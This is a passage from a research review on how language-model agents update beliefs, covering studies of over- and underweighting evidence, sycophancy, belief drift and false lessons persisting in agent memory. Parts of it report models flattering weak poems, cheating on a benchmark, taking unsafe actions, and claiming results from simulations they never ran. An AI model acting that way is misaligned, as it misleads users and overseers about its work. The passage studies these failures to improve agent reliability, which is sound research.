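Suppose the new library is faster, and the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is. The agent sees six unfavourable speed tests in a row, then ordinary results, 60% of them favourable. The six bad results should mislead it, and a Bayesian's belief in the truth falls to 8%. With *k* = 0.5 it falls only to 24%, and with *k* = 2 it falls to 0.2%. The designer then records how many ordinary results the agent needs before its belief in the truth is above 0.5 again, and the share of runs in which this never happens. A Bayesian needs 35 on average, and more than 200 in fewer than 1% of runs.

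No experiment can run long enough to show that an agent will never recover, but longer runs can distinguish delay from lock-in. If the share of runs that haven't recovered keeps falling towards zero as runs lengthen from 200 to 400 to 800 results, the agent is slow, but if the share levels off above zero, some runs are probably stuck. The designer should also check the final beliefs, because an agent can recover briefly and fall back. Detecting rare failures takes many runs. Even if all of 100 runs recover, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

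The test should cover several update weights, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. A designer can have a language model judge each likelihood ratio and a program update the belief with the chosen *k*, since the designer can't set *k* directly inside the model. Edwards proposed a similar division of work for people. The model should also take the test while updating the belief itself, after a regression has measured its natural weight. Some runs should give favourable and unfavourable results different weights, since this difference can cause lock-in even when the agent overweights neither.

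The procedure differs for each of the three stores:

- **Context:** the agent sees all the results in one session.
- **Agent memory:** the agent sees the misleading results in one session and writes notes. It then gets the accurate results in later sessions that begin with those notes. In a control condition, the designer deletes the notes to see whether they were what kept the false belief alive.
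- **Online fine-tuning:** the misleading results form one round of training data and the accurate results form later rounds. The designer varies the size of the training step instead of *k*, and reads the belief in a fresh session after each round.

Each condition needs two versions. In one, the accurate results arrive whatever the agent does. In the other, they arrive only if the agent chooses to test the new library. An agent that recovers in the first version but not in the second has a problem with exploration, not with the weight it gives to evidence.

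The closest existing test is by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave language models evidence about a biased coin, either as a list of tosses or as a summary of the counts, and then usually added 16 new tosses. They fitted the model's final estimate to both sets of evidence:

final estimate = constant + *a* × old share of heads + *S* × new share of heads

The weight of the old belief, measured in tosses, is

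*w* = *m* × *a* / *S*

where *m* is the number of new tosses. For a Bayesian who has already seen 64 tosses, *w* is 64. The ratio has a practical advantage: if a model reports all its probabilities too close to 0.5, *a* and *S* shrink by the same factor and *w* stays the same. In nine models, 64 tosses were worth anywhere from 20 to 53 new ones as a list and 9 to 151 as a summary, so a recovery test should also vary the form in which an agent stores its evidence. Li and colleagues added at most 32 new tosses, which is too few to tell a slow recovery from none. They also used a neutral passage of text as a control in some conditions, and a recovery test needs the same control to check whether a belief fades merely because more text follows it.

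The designer needs different scores in a drifting world, because the next change may make an old false belief true again. If the faster library switches at random, about once every 100 tests, the designer can record how long the agent takes to notice each switch, how often it changes its mind when no switch has occurred, and how much of the time it is wrong. All three are necessary. For example, an agent that believes only its latest speed test notices each switch after fewer than two tests on average, but it is wrong 40% of the time. AdaExploreBench, with its hidden change of rule, and Kim and colleagues' test with changing facts already measure parts of this, though they test models only with their existing update weights.

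## Do language models overweight or underweight what is in their context?

Researchers have found some language models that update too little on new evidence, some that update too much, and some that follow Bayes' rule very closely. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks the models were given. A model tends to update accurately if its prompt contains enough information to calculate how strong the evidence is and it writes out the calculation. If either is missing, it can update too little or too much.

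### Models that move too little

Underweighting is easiest to see in models trained only to predict text, without further training as assistants. Imran and colleagues gave such models a short remark, such as one about the kind of books someone likes, and measured how far it shifted the odds between two possible favourite novelists. Across the ten models whose results they list, the odds typically moved only 30% to 48% as far as the models' own word probabilities implied. Larger models followed the evidence more consistently, and the study's measure of this consistency, the BCC, had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. But the larger models still moved too little. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the shift was typically 39% of the implied amount at 3 billion parameters and 48% at 15 billion, the largest size in the study.

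Imran and colleagues leave the cause open, but they found that the slope was lower for remarks to which the models gave a low probability. The probability of an unusual remark may depend on its wording as much as on its meaning, which would add noise to the likelihoods and lower the slope.

A model can also become more confident without receiving new evidence. He et al. had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. The Martingale Score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. A positive score indicates entrenchment, meaning that reasoning tends to push high and low starting beliefs further apart. The score averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. At 0.10, if a model starts at 0.75 on one question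 and 0.25 on another, the gap typically widens from 0.5 to 0.55 in a single step of reasoning. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking barely changed the average. In forecasting, the setups with scores further from zero also tended to give less accurate probabilities.

In long games, models can update correctly at first and then respond less and less to new evidence. Sobotka and colleagues had models play repeated rounds against an opponent of one of two types, and read each model's belief about the opponent's type from its internal activity. In Llama 3.1 70B, the opponent's early moves shifted this belief by about the right amount, but later moves shifted it too little. The BCC of the internal beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of these games, and by the third turn in poker and in a word game with a hidden impostor. The prompts were short, so an overlong context can't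 be the cause. The opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from the model's internal activity and those in the middle were the hardest, so the model may be losing some of the evidence.

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), a research agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on revising its beliefs. Its tests may still have influenced its conclusions, but an observer would find it hard to tell which test changed which belief. The paper proposes a protocol that requires the agent to link every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence.

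### Models that move too far

When real data arrive, models often make the opposite error and overreact. Akke and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 search for good proteins, catalysts and chemical reactions. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a small batch of candidates and then saw their measured results. All five models overreacted to the results by both the Martingale Score and excess movement, even after the correction for noisy readings. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as on average after later ones.

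Overconfident starting beliefs can also make the Martingale Score negative, mainly at the first step, when data correct them. But the scores stayed negative at every later step, when the models' beliefs rested mostly on data, so overconfident starting beliefs probably don't explain all of the negative scores.

Akke and colleagues trace the behaviour to what they call context-stickiness, a tendency to choose candidates close to those already in the context. When the models reasoned before choosing, their proposals stayed closer to earlier candidates than did the proposals of every statistical method except one, which only changes a single component of the best candidate so far. The models were somewhat less sticky when they answered without reasoning. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning, but a stronger intention to explore didn't lead to more novel proposals. Explicitly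 telling the models to explore had no effect either.

To test whether the text itself was responsible, the researchers deleted the list of past results from the prompt. The model could still learn from those results through a statistical tool that recommended candidates and accounted for its own uncertainty. The model's choices then became about as exploratory as those of Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks options at random in proportion to their chance of being best. The model's stated intentions also began to match its choices. The deletion had no clear effect on how good the candidates were, perhaps because local search works well on some of the datasets.

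Stickiness and overweighting are separate faults, although they occurred together here. A model could draw the right conclusion from each result and still propose only close neighbours of what it has seen, leaving it with accurate beliefs about a small part of the search space.

A model can also give new evidence too much influence by discounting what it already believed. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how probable a model found various answers to a problem, then showed it an answer from an outside source. In one problem, the model was asked for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and then told that a calculator had returned 137. Across nine models, the weight on the original log-odds, which corresponds to *d* in Grether's formula, was between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems, instead of 1. At a weight of 0.4, a model that was 95% sure of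 one answer over another treats the new evidence as if it had been only 76% sure. A reliable calculator deserves a lot of weight, but its reliability should be counted in the likelihood ratio and is no reason to discount the prior as well.

These models could often identify the outside answer as wrong. In logic puzzles, they adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected in separate trials. Kawada and Kellis conclude that the ability to check evidence is separate from the ability to use the result of that check in an answer.

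### Contradiction and persuasion

Models react especially strongly to disagreement. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B model 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. After answering, the model received advice supposedly from another language model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy, and answered again. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could control whether it agreed or disagreed.

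The model's confidence in its first answer fell 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes when the advice disagreed, but rose only 1.1 times as far as prescribed when the advice agreed (these ratios are the update weight *k*). When the model couldn't see its first answer, it switched after 85% of the disagreements. The researchers had aimed for questions that it would get right about three quarters of the time, so most of the answers it abandoned must have been correct.

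Gemma took the adviser's stated accuracy into account, but not nearly enough. Advice that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin flip and should change nothing, but Gemma usually accepted it unless its confidence in its own answer was above 77%. The threshold was 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70% accuracy. A Bayesian would have switched only when its confidence was below 60% in the first case and below 70% in the second.

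In the speed test, an agent with these two update weights at every level of confidence (*k* = 2.58 for results that contradict its belief and 1.1 for results that agree) would tend to move away from certainty in either direction. It wouldn't lock in a false belief, but it would never settle on the truth either.

Developers often call a related problem sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A general habit of agreeing can't fully explain Gemma's behaviour, because the advice came from a supposed third party and the model gave supporting advice nearly its correct weight. However, in *BayesBench* (2026), models that took part in a simulated conversation showed a persistent bias in favour of the user, compared with models that only observed the same evidence.

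Longer conversations can also change a model's opinions on moral and political questions, which is often called belief drift. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded models' answers, had the models debate or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When another model tried to persuade it with facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures. The models' actions, such as which tool they chose for a task, also changed, but not always by the same amount as their stated beliefs.

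Nobody can say how far a good argument about a moral dilemma should move a model, so these percentages don't measure overweighting directly. The debates also used questions on which the models already tended to disagree. Random variation between answers seems unlikely to explain the effect of reading, at least for GPT-5, which changed 13.5% of its political answers after reading but only 1.7% after doing its own web research on the same topics.

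Geng and colleagues then removed the sentences most relevant to each question. On a small set of texts and questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, with or without the 200 most relevant sentences. For progressive texts, removing those sentences lowered the rate from 70% to 53%. The researchers suspect that a text's general framing influences the model more than its specific information does. If so, the model is giving weight to something that is barely evidence. But they chose the sentences by similarity of wording and topic, which can miss a relevant argument made in other terms.

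### The pull of a model's own choices

Gemma switched answers after only 39% of disagreements when its first answer stayed in the context, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. Having its own answer in the context, even without any advice, left it about 21 percentage points too confident. But when the researchers replaced its answer to an easy question with a wrong one, Gemma corrected it about three quarters of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the answer in its context.

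The two errors partly cancel. After contrary advice, Gemma was overconfident by 9 points when its answer was visible and underconfident by 30 when it was hidden. A researcher who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model underweights contradiction. But after subtracting the confidence boost from the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma still gave contrary advice twice its proper weight. GPT-4o also showed both biases.

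A similar attachment to past choices appeared in much older models. *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) had Claude 1.2 choose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines and fitted a learning rule to its choices. The gain was 0.86 after better-than-expected results and 0.08 after worse-than-expected ones. With those gains, the estimated payout rate of a machine that pays out 25% of the time ends up averaging 78%.

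The bias reversed for machines the model hadn't chosen, where bad results counted more than good ones. In both cases, the model learned more from results that made its choice look right. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt attributed the choices to someone else. People show a milder version of the same pattern, and seven other models, including GPT-4, also updated asymmetrically. The exact gains are somewhat uncertain because the rule infers them from choices alone, and a model that repeats a choice for some other reason can look as if it ignores bad results.

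### Models that come close to Bayes' rule

These errors nearly disappear under the right conditions. In their protein task, Filbry and colleagues told the models the prior and how likely each of eight kinds of protein was to produce each measurement. The models then chose up to six experiments and stated their beliefs after each one. Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the correct protein a probability over 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did.

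With their reasoning modes on, the same models came close to the exact answer regardless of how many experiments they had run. Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the Bayesian agent. The models set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

A harder version of the task had no exact formula, so a solver had to estimate the probabilities by simulation. Models could not do this by reasoning alone. They identified simulation as necessary, but some reported the output of simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again came close to the correct probabilities.

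Writing down an intermediate step also helped in the coin experiments of Li and colleagues, where models had given 64 old tosses as much weight as 9 to 151 new ones. Once a reasoning step put the counts of heads and tails into the context, the models gave them as much weight as 58 to 67 new ones, whether the prompt had listed or summarized the old tosses. The answers followed the written counts even when the counts were wrong. Model size made no such difference, and a model with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than one with 8 billion.

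Li and colleagues think that models store an answer without the amount of evidence behind it, and must work that amount out again from the text each time. They tested this by changing a model's internal activity so that it gave the answer it would have given after a particular list of tosses, even though no such list was in the context. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses erased this artificial belief, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. But in a model with a different architecture, the belief persisted.

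### What explains the conflict

The studies that look contradictory gave their models quite different tasks:

| Study | What the model received | Could it calculate the strength of the evidence? | Did it write out its reasoning first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filbry and colleagues | Measurements with known probabilities | Yes | Yes | Nearly exact |
| Filbry and colleagues | The same | Yes | No | Large errors |
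| Li and colleagues | Coin tosses | Yes | Yes, the counts | Nearly exact |
| Li and colleagues | The same | Yes | No | Errors in both directions |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Advice of stated accuracy | Yes | No | Contrary advice overweighted |
| Akke and colleagues | Laboratory results | No | Yes | Overreaction |
| He and colleagues | Nothing new during the reasoning | No | Yes | Entrenchment |
| Imran and colleagues | A short remark | No | No | Underweighting |

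The models got close to Bayes' rule only when they could calculate the strength of the evidence and also wrote something out. Filbry and colleagues and Li and colleagues each gave the same models the same evidence with and without the written step, and accuracy changed sharply. These tests are more reliable than comparisons across studies, where the models and tasks also differ. The written step has to be the right calculation, though. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models roughly followed Bayes' rule in a courtroom task, but their deviations persisted even when the prompt told them to update as a Bayesian would.

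This is a problem for agents, because their evidence rarely comes with a likelihood. An agent reading an error log has to judge for itself how often the same message would appear if the cause were something else, and reasoning can't make up for a bad judgement. Filbry and colleagues tested a closer case in a game of twenty questions about animals, where the model supplied its own likelihoods. Reasoning made the updates much more consistent, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the test measured only consistency, so the model could still have been wrong about, for example, how often a given animal swims.

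The strength of the prior explains less than one might expect, even though He and colleagues found entrenchment in subjects that models know a lot about. Akke and colleagues removed this knowledge in stages, first replacing the names of chemicals with generic labels, then replacing the whole problem with meaningless categories such as cars and trees. The models overreacted by similar amounts in the original and both altered versions. The results of the two studies more likely differ because models received new data in only one of them. Reasoning tends to build on a model's first opinion until new data arrive and largely displace it.

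Signal strength matters more. A model that updates by roughly the same amount on every signal will overweight weak signals and underweight strong ones. For example, if every signal shifts its log-odds by 1, the model gives a speed test that is right 60% of the time two and a half times its proper weight, and a test that is right 95% of the time about a third of its proper weight.

Llama 3.1 70B came close to this in poker. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 of its beliefs about an opponent's cards with exact calculations. Its updates were three to six times too large and had almost no relation to what the evidence justified (a correlation of 0.06). It put the probability of a very weak hand at 17%, when the right figure was 66%. Gemma's reactions to advice fit the same pattern. Its thresholds imply that, on the log-odds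 scale, it gave contrary advice about six times its proper weight when the adviser was right 60% of the time, and just under four times when the adviser was right 70%. People overweight weak signals too, but by much less.

The source of the evidence also affects how much weight models give it. Kawada and Kellis gave models the same value either as a sentence from the user or as the output of a tool, and the models discounted their own prior more when the value came from the tool. An agent gets most of its evidence from tools, so it may be more exposed to this error than a chatbot. The source also matters for the effects of the model's own choices and of taking part in a conversation, which shrink or vanish when the same information concerns someone else.

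Findings conflict partly because researchers measure a model's belief in different ways. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next toss closely followed the share of heads in a list of 64 tosses, with a slope of 0.74. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, the three smallest models gave answers that followed the list with slopes of only 0.02 to 0.32. A researcher using the first method would conclude that the model had learned from the list, while one using the second might conclude that it had ignored the list. Even two questions with the same correct answer could give different estimates of how firmly a model held a belief. Under one question, no amount of evidence changed the belief, while under the other, the belief carried as much weight as 54 tosses.

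Two results suggest that models give early evidence more weight than later evidence of the same strength. The laboratory models reacted most strongly to their first batch of data, and Llama's updates in the games shrank after the early rounds. However, one study found the early updates too large, while the other found them about right. A test with a single update would miss this pattern, so *BayesBench* tracks beliefs over several turns. It found that larger models were better at telling biased coins apart but could make predictions that were too extreme.

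An agent that reads laboratory results or criticism probably needs to react less to new evidence, while one deep into a long task may need to react more. For most agents, the overreaction that Akke and colleagues found seems the most relevant warning, because their models reasoned, used real data and had to judge its strength themselves. But the search tasks were small, and the researchers had to infer the models' beliefs from their written reasoning and choices.

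### Why these errors usually end with the session

A session doesn't change the model's weights, and the context disappears when the session ends, so the next session starts without the misleading result, the persuasive argument or the model's own earlier answer.

Experiments that remove part of the text show the same thing on a smaller scale. With no advice and its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average. It was overconfident by 21 points only when the answer was visible. Deleting the list of past results also removed much of the stickiness in the laboratory tasks. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after a debate or a text, and do not establish how long the changes would last if the conversation continued.

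Forgetting protects an agent from lock-in, but it also stops the agent from learning. Suppose an agent runs one speed test in each session, acts on the result and saves nothing. It will choose the wrong version of the library in 40% of its sessions, however many it completes. If it saved every result and followed Bayes' rule, it would have about a 98% chance of favoring the right version after 99 sessions.

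Each false belief is temporary, but the tendency to overweight or underweight evidence outlasts the session because it comes from the model's weights. A model that treats a coin flip as good advice will do so again in later sessions and in every other copy running at the same time.

Errors can also outlast the session in what the agent leaves behind. If it rewrites a program to avoid the library it wrongly considers slow, the program stays that way. A developer may later train the model on a record of the session. If the agent saves its false conclusion in a note, later sessions will start with it.

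## Why do mistaken lessons persist in an agent's memory?

Agents often fail to correct a wrong saved note after later experience, even when they can edit or delete their notes at any time.

### From one bad event to a standing rule

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, give the example of an agent that calls an online service several times and gets no reply before the calls time out. The service may have broken down for good, or it may only be limiting how many requests it accepts per minute. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a lesson from such an event can spread to later lessons. Put together, the two accounts give this cycle:

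1. The agent writes "API X failed" in its memory (an API is the interface through which programs use a service).
2. In a later session, a new task involves the same service, and a search of the memory brings up the note.
3. The agent avoids the service and uses a slower alternative, so it never finds out that the service works again.
4. It saves a record of the session, in which it completed the task without the service.
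5. When it next draws general lessons from its records, it finds several successful tasks that all used the alternative, and writes a broader rule to use the alternative for this kind of work.

Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. The error is now part of a new rule, and deleting the original note won't remove it.

An agent can fall into this cycle even if its judgement is sound at every step. Several timeouts are real evidence of a fault, and it is sensible to avoid a faulty service. But an agent that avoids the service stops getting evidence about it. This is the hot stove effect again, except that a note makes the avoidance outlast the session.

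### What a note leaves out

A note such as "the new version is slower" doesn't say how many speed tests it is based on. If it is based on only one, and a later session treats the note as 95% reliable, the session gives that test as much weight as about seven tests.

The agent also can't weigh the next result correctly, because the right response to a favourable test depends on whether the note is based on one test or fifty. If the new version is really faster and agents always keep their first verdict, 40% of them will be permanently wrong. If they replace the verdict whenever a test contradicts it, they will do no better than agents that save nothing.

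Liao and colleagues make the same complaint about their example. Changing "API X failed" to "API X works" only replaces one certainty with another, and the next timeout changes it back. In their alternative, BeliefMem, the agent stores several possible explanations, each with its own probability, and sees all of them when it searches its memory. Supporting evidence raises the probability of an explanation:

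new probability = 1 − (1 − old probability) × (1 − strength of the new evidence)

BeliefMem gives each conclusion in an agent's memory a probability, which can't go above 0.99 and which evidence for a competing explanation cuts to 0.25. Researchers tested it by planting false conclusions in the memory of an agent that does household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. With BeliefMem, the agent corrected nearly twice as many of them as it did with a memory that stores single conclusions, and it needed 4.75 steps on average.

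Part of this speed probably comes from overreaction. A new conclusion starts at 0.7 or higher, which would give a single speed test at least twice its proper weight. One contrary observation, however weak, then cuts even a well-supported conclusion to 0.25. This helps when the stored conclusion is false, but it would also make the agent doubt true conclusions too easily. Liao and colleagues describe the numbers as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

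An agent's notes can also leave out the conditions under which a lesson holds. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to go ahead without checking, and the agent then writes a general rule against asking for confirmation. Even if the note keeps the original conditions, the agent may infer a broader rule when it reads the note during a different task. In tests on several Claude models, memories of harmless interactions led to unsafe actions, flattery of weak poems, false objections to sound arguments, and cheating on a benchmark.

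*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an especially clear example of an overly broad rule. In one of its games, the player combines ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 wrote a rule to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a whole family of combinations is worthless, and that otherwise a quarter of them work. One failure should raise the probability that the family is worthless to 57%, and it would take 11 failures in a row to reach 95%. If the agent adopts a rule that forbids the whole family after one failure, it is treating that failure as proof. As long as it follows the rule, it will never see a success that would show the rule is wrong.

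### A false note on an island

Researchers can test whether a false note harms an agent by erasing it and seeing whether the agent does better. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, did this with agents that had explored a simulated island. Each of 13 agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, controlled a body that could walk, jump, and carry, place or throw objects. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent 30 hours there without an assigned task. Every hour the session ended and the island reset, but the agent kept its memory files. One file was a log of events, and another held the lessons the agent had drawn.

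The researchers then gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 novices whose memory files were empty. Experience helped on most tasks. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks, compared with two of the novices. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, the highest point on the island, compared with 3.5 for the novices.

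Experience gave agents no clear advantage when the task was to build a single tower as tall as possible. Two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any novice's. Agent 7 was among the weakest builders. Its notes included the false claim that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this claim and ran the edited and original agents five times each. The edited agent built significantly taller towers.

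The two versions differed only in that claim, so this is good evidence that the note caused the lower towers. Seeing that a poor builder had a false note would be much weaker evidence. Erasing true notes had the opposite effect. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra blocks, and without that note its average fell from six towers to two.

A true note can also do harm. Agent 1 had learned that jumping before a throw sends a block much higher. Without this note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire. But when it was free to choose its method, it got more objects onto the Spire without the note than with it. It had apparently gone back to carrying and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

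An agent that throws its blocks learns nothing new about placing them, which may be why agent 7 kept its false belief. Another agent corrected a similar mistake. It had recorded as a fact that the rock couldn't be placed, but later tried again at a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock as a step to reach the Spire. Such corrections depend on the agent happening to try again, and the agents rarely deleted anything they had written.

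The researchers chose only three agents to edit, so the study doesn't show how common harmful notes are. Results from the other tasks suggest that the agents' notes did more good than harm overall.

### Raw records and summaries

An agent can save the complete record of what it did and saw instead of writing a lesson. Later sessions can then look at the evidence directly, although long records take up more of the context. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured what a model loses by summarising in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 could already solve all 19 without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19 when it used its lessons.

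When the model instead summarised the same correct solutions all together, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage must have come from the repeated updating.

A longer run with the same kind of puzzle separated the possible causes by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory:

| What the model could do with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
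| Only add notes, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the influence of earlier notes on later ones seems to do at least as much damage as rewriting, which they call the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting gained 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes gained another 20. A model that can see its old lessons seems to interpret new puzzles in terms of them, much as Rabin and Schrag's biased agent misreads evidence that contradicts its beliefs.

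Stronger agents with full control over their own memory had the same problem to different degrees. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of a set of puzzles without memory, reached 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then down to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and then down to 48%, which was still better than its score without memory.

Zhang and colleagues also tried erasing a single note from the memory of an agent that shops in a simulated online store. The note described a procedure that kept the agent clicking through to the next page of results when it should have bought something. The agent succeeded more often without the note.

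Keeping raw records doesn't always work best, however. Li and colleagues tested agents on 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The agents played each game five or ten times, using one of six memory methods, including one that saved nothing between attempts. The researchers compared the methods on peak score, average score and two measures of improvement. With the model Kimi K3, keeping complete histories ranked first on three of the four measures and tied for first on average score.

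With Opus 5, complete histories did not come first on any of them. Their peak score was 60.9, compared with 66.1 for EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt. EvoTest also produced the overly broad rule about gems, so a method can produce some very bad rules and still do better on average. The same model scored 74.5 in OpenCode, a general coding agent that lets the model decide when to look back at earlier results and when to check a plan. Having access to the evidence at the right moment may matter more than how the agent stores it.

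### How an error can outlive its rule

Wang and colleagues tested a compromise in which the agent keeps its raw records and their outcomes permanently, but writes rules only for the task at hand and discards them afterwards. They compared it with storing only records, only rules, or both. Agents spent ten rounds learning from training tasks in ALFWorld, the shopping simulation WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. They then attempted separate test tasks. The table gives the percentage that each agent completed:

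| Model and tasks | Records stored | Rules stored | Both stored | Records stored, rules discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
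| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Discarding the rules gave the best result of the four in every row except the last, where Gemma did better with both records and rules. In ALFWorld, Gemma also did slightly better (98.0%) with Reflexion, an older method that saves the agent's written reflections on its attempts. Both margins are small compared with the variation between runs. In seven of the nine rows, adding stored rules to stored records made the agent perform worse.

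The table may exaggerate the benefit of discarding rules, because this design also chose for each task whether to write guidance, and what kind, based on what had worked on similar tasks. A fairer comparison used variants that differed in whether the agent kept its guidance for later tasks. In ALFWorld, Llama completed 26.7% of tasks when it kept the guidance and 54.7% when it didn't. Qwen completed 92.7% and 96.0%. In WebShop, discarding the guidance gained Llama 12.3 points and Qwen 6.7.

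Stored rules can do considerable harm, but this doesn't show that error reproduction is the cause, because a bad rule would also do harm if the agent just kept rereading it. Wang and colleagues found that earlier rules were statistically associated with the rules agents wrote later, which fits error reproduction but doesn't prove it. A direct test would delete a false rule, keep the records the agent made while following it, and check whether the agent writes the rule again. Cloos and colleagues avoided this complication on the island by erasing the false belief from both the log of events and the list of lessons.

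### Mistakes in raw records

Discarding every rule doesn't remove all errors, because the records themselves may contain mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that look up similar past tasks and use them as examples. The agents answered questions about hospital records, planned the path of a car, or identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

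The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, even when that output was wrong. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Because of it, a driving agent that saved all its attempts succeeded only 32.5% of the time, while one that used a fixed set of correct examples and saved no new ones succeeded 40.5% of the time. An agent that saved only attempts close to the correct answer succeeded 50.9% of the time.

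To measure the effect of stored mistakes, the researchers gave the driving agent the same examples with correct outputs in place of the stored ones. Performance improved immediately. For the agent that saved everything, the performance gap between its real memory and this error-free version grew over time, as each copied mistake became another example to copy. For the agent that saved only good attempts, the gap shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks its own memory worked better than the error-free one.

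This is compatible with the good results for raw records because those records were different. Zhang and colleagues supplied correct solutions, and Wang and colleagues stored the outcome of every attempt. The agents in the older study saved a task and their response to it, but not whether the response had worked. A failed attempt then looks like any other example, so a raw record is useful as evidence only if the agent can tell how the attempt turned out.

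### How long a planted error lasts

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, planted errors in an assistant's memory so that they could follow each one from the moment it entered. They changed 133 facts in the memory of an assistant that holds long conversations about text and images, and 80% of the false facts were still there at the end of the conversation. The false facts led to wrong answers to 45% of the questions that depended on them, and in 97% of those wrong answers the assistant quoted the altered record as its evidence. Harmless edits to the same records, which only reordered the sentences, led to wrong answers to 2% of the questions.

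A false fact raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when something did. An agent that merges many records into one summary may lose the extra copies of the correct fact that provide this protection.

The assistant was bad at finding these errors by itself. Without feedback on whether its answers were right, it saw no problem in two thirds of the cases with false facts. It could check an answer only against its memory, which contained the same false fact. When it did learn that an answer was wrong, it usually assumed that the record was correct and that it had misread it.

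Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted an error in the third turn of a conversation and followed it for 12 more turns in two small models with 7 billion parameters. The error appeared in roughly 60% of the models' ordinary answers one turn later, but in only about 5% twelve turns later. It remained in memory for longer, and a direct question could still bring it out after it had disappeared from ordinary conversation. Someone who reads only an agent's normal output may therefore think an error is gone when it isn't.

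The error gradually faded from a memory that the model rewrote after every turn, but it stayed in a memory that kept each turn as a separate entry. Rewriting loses both true and false details, so it helped to remove the mistake here even though it had ruined the correct lessons about puzzles.

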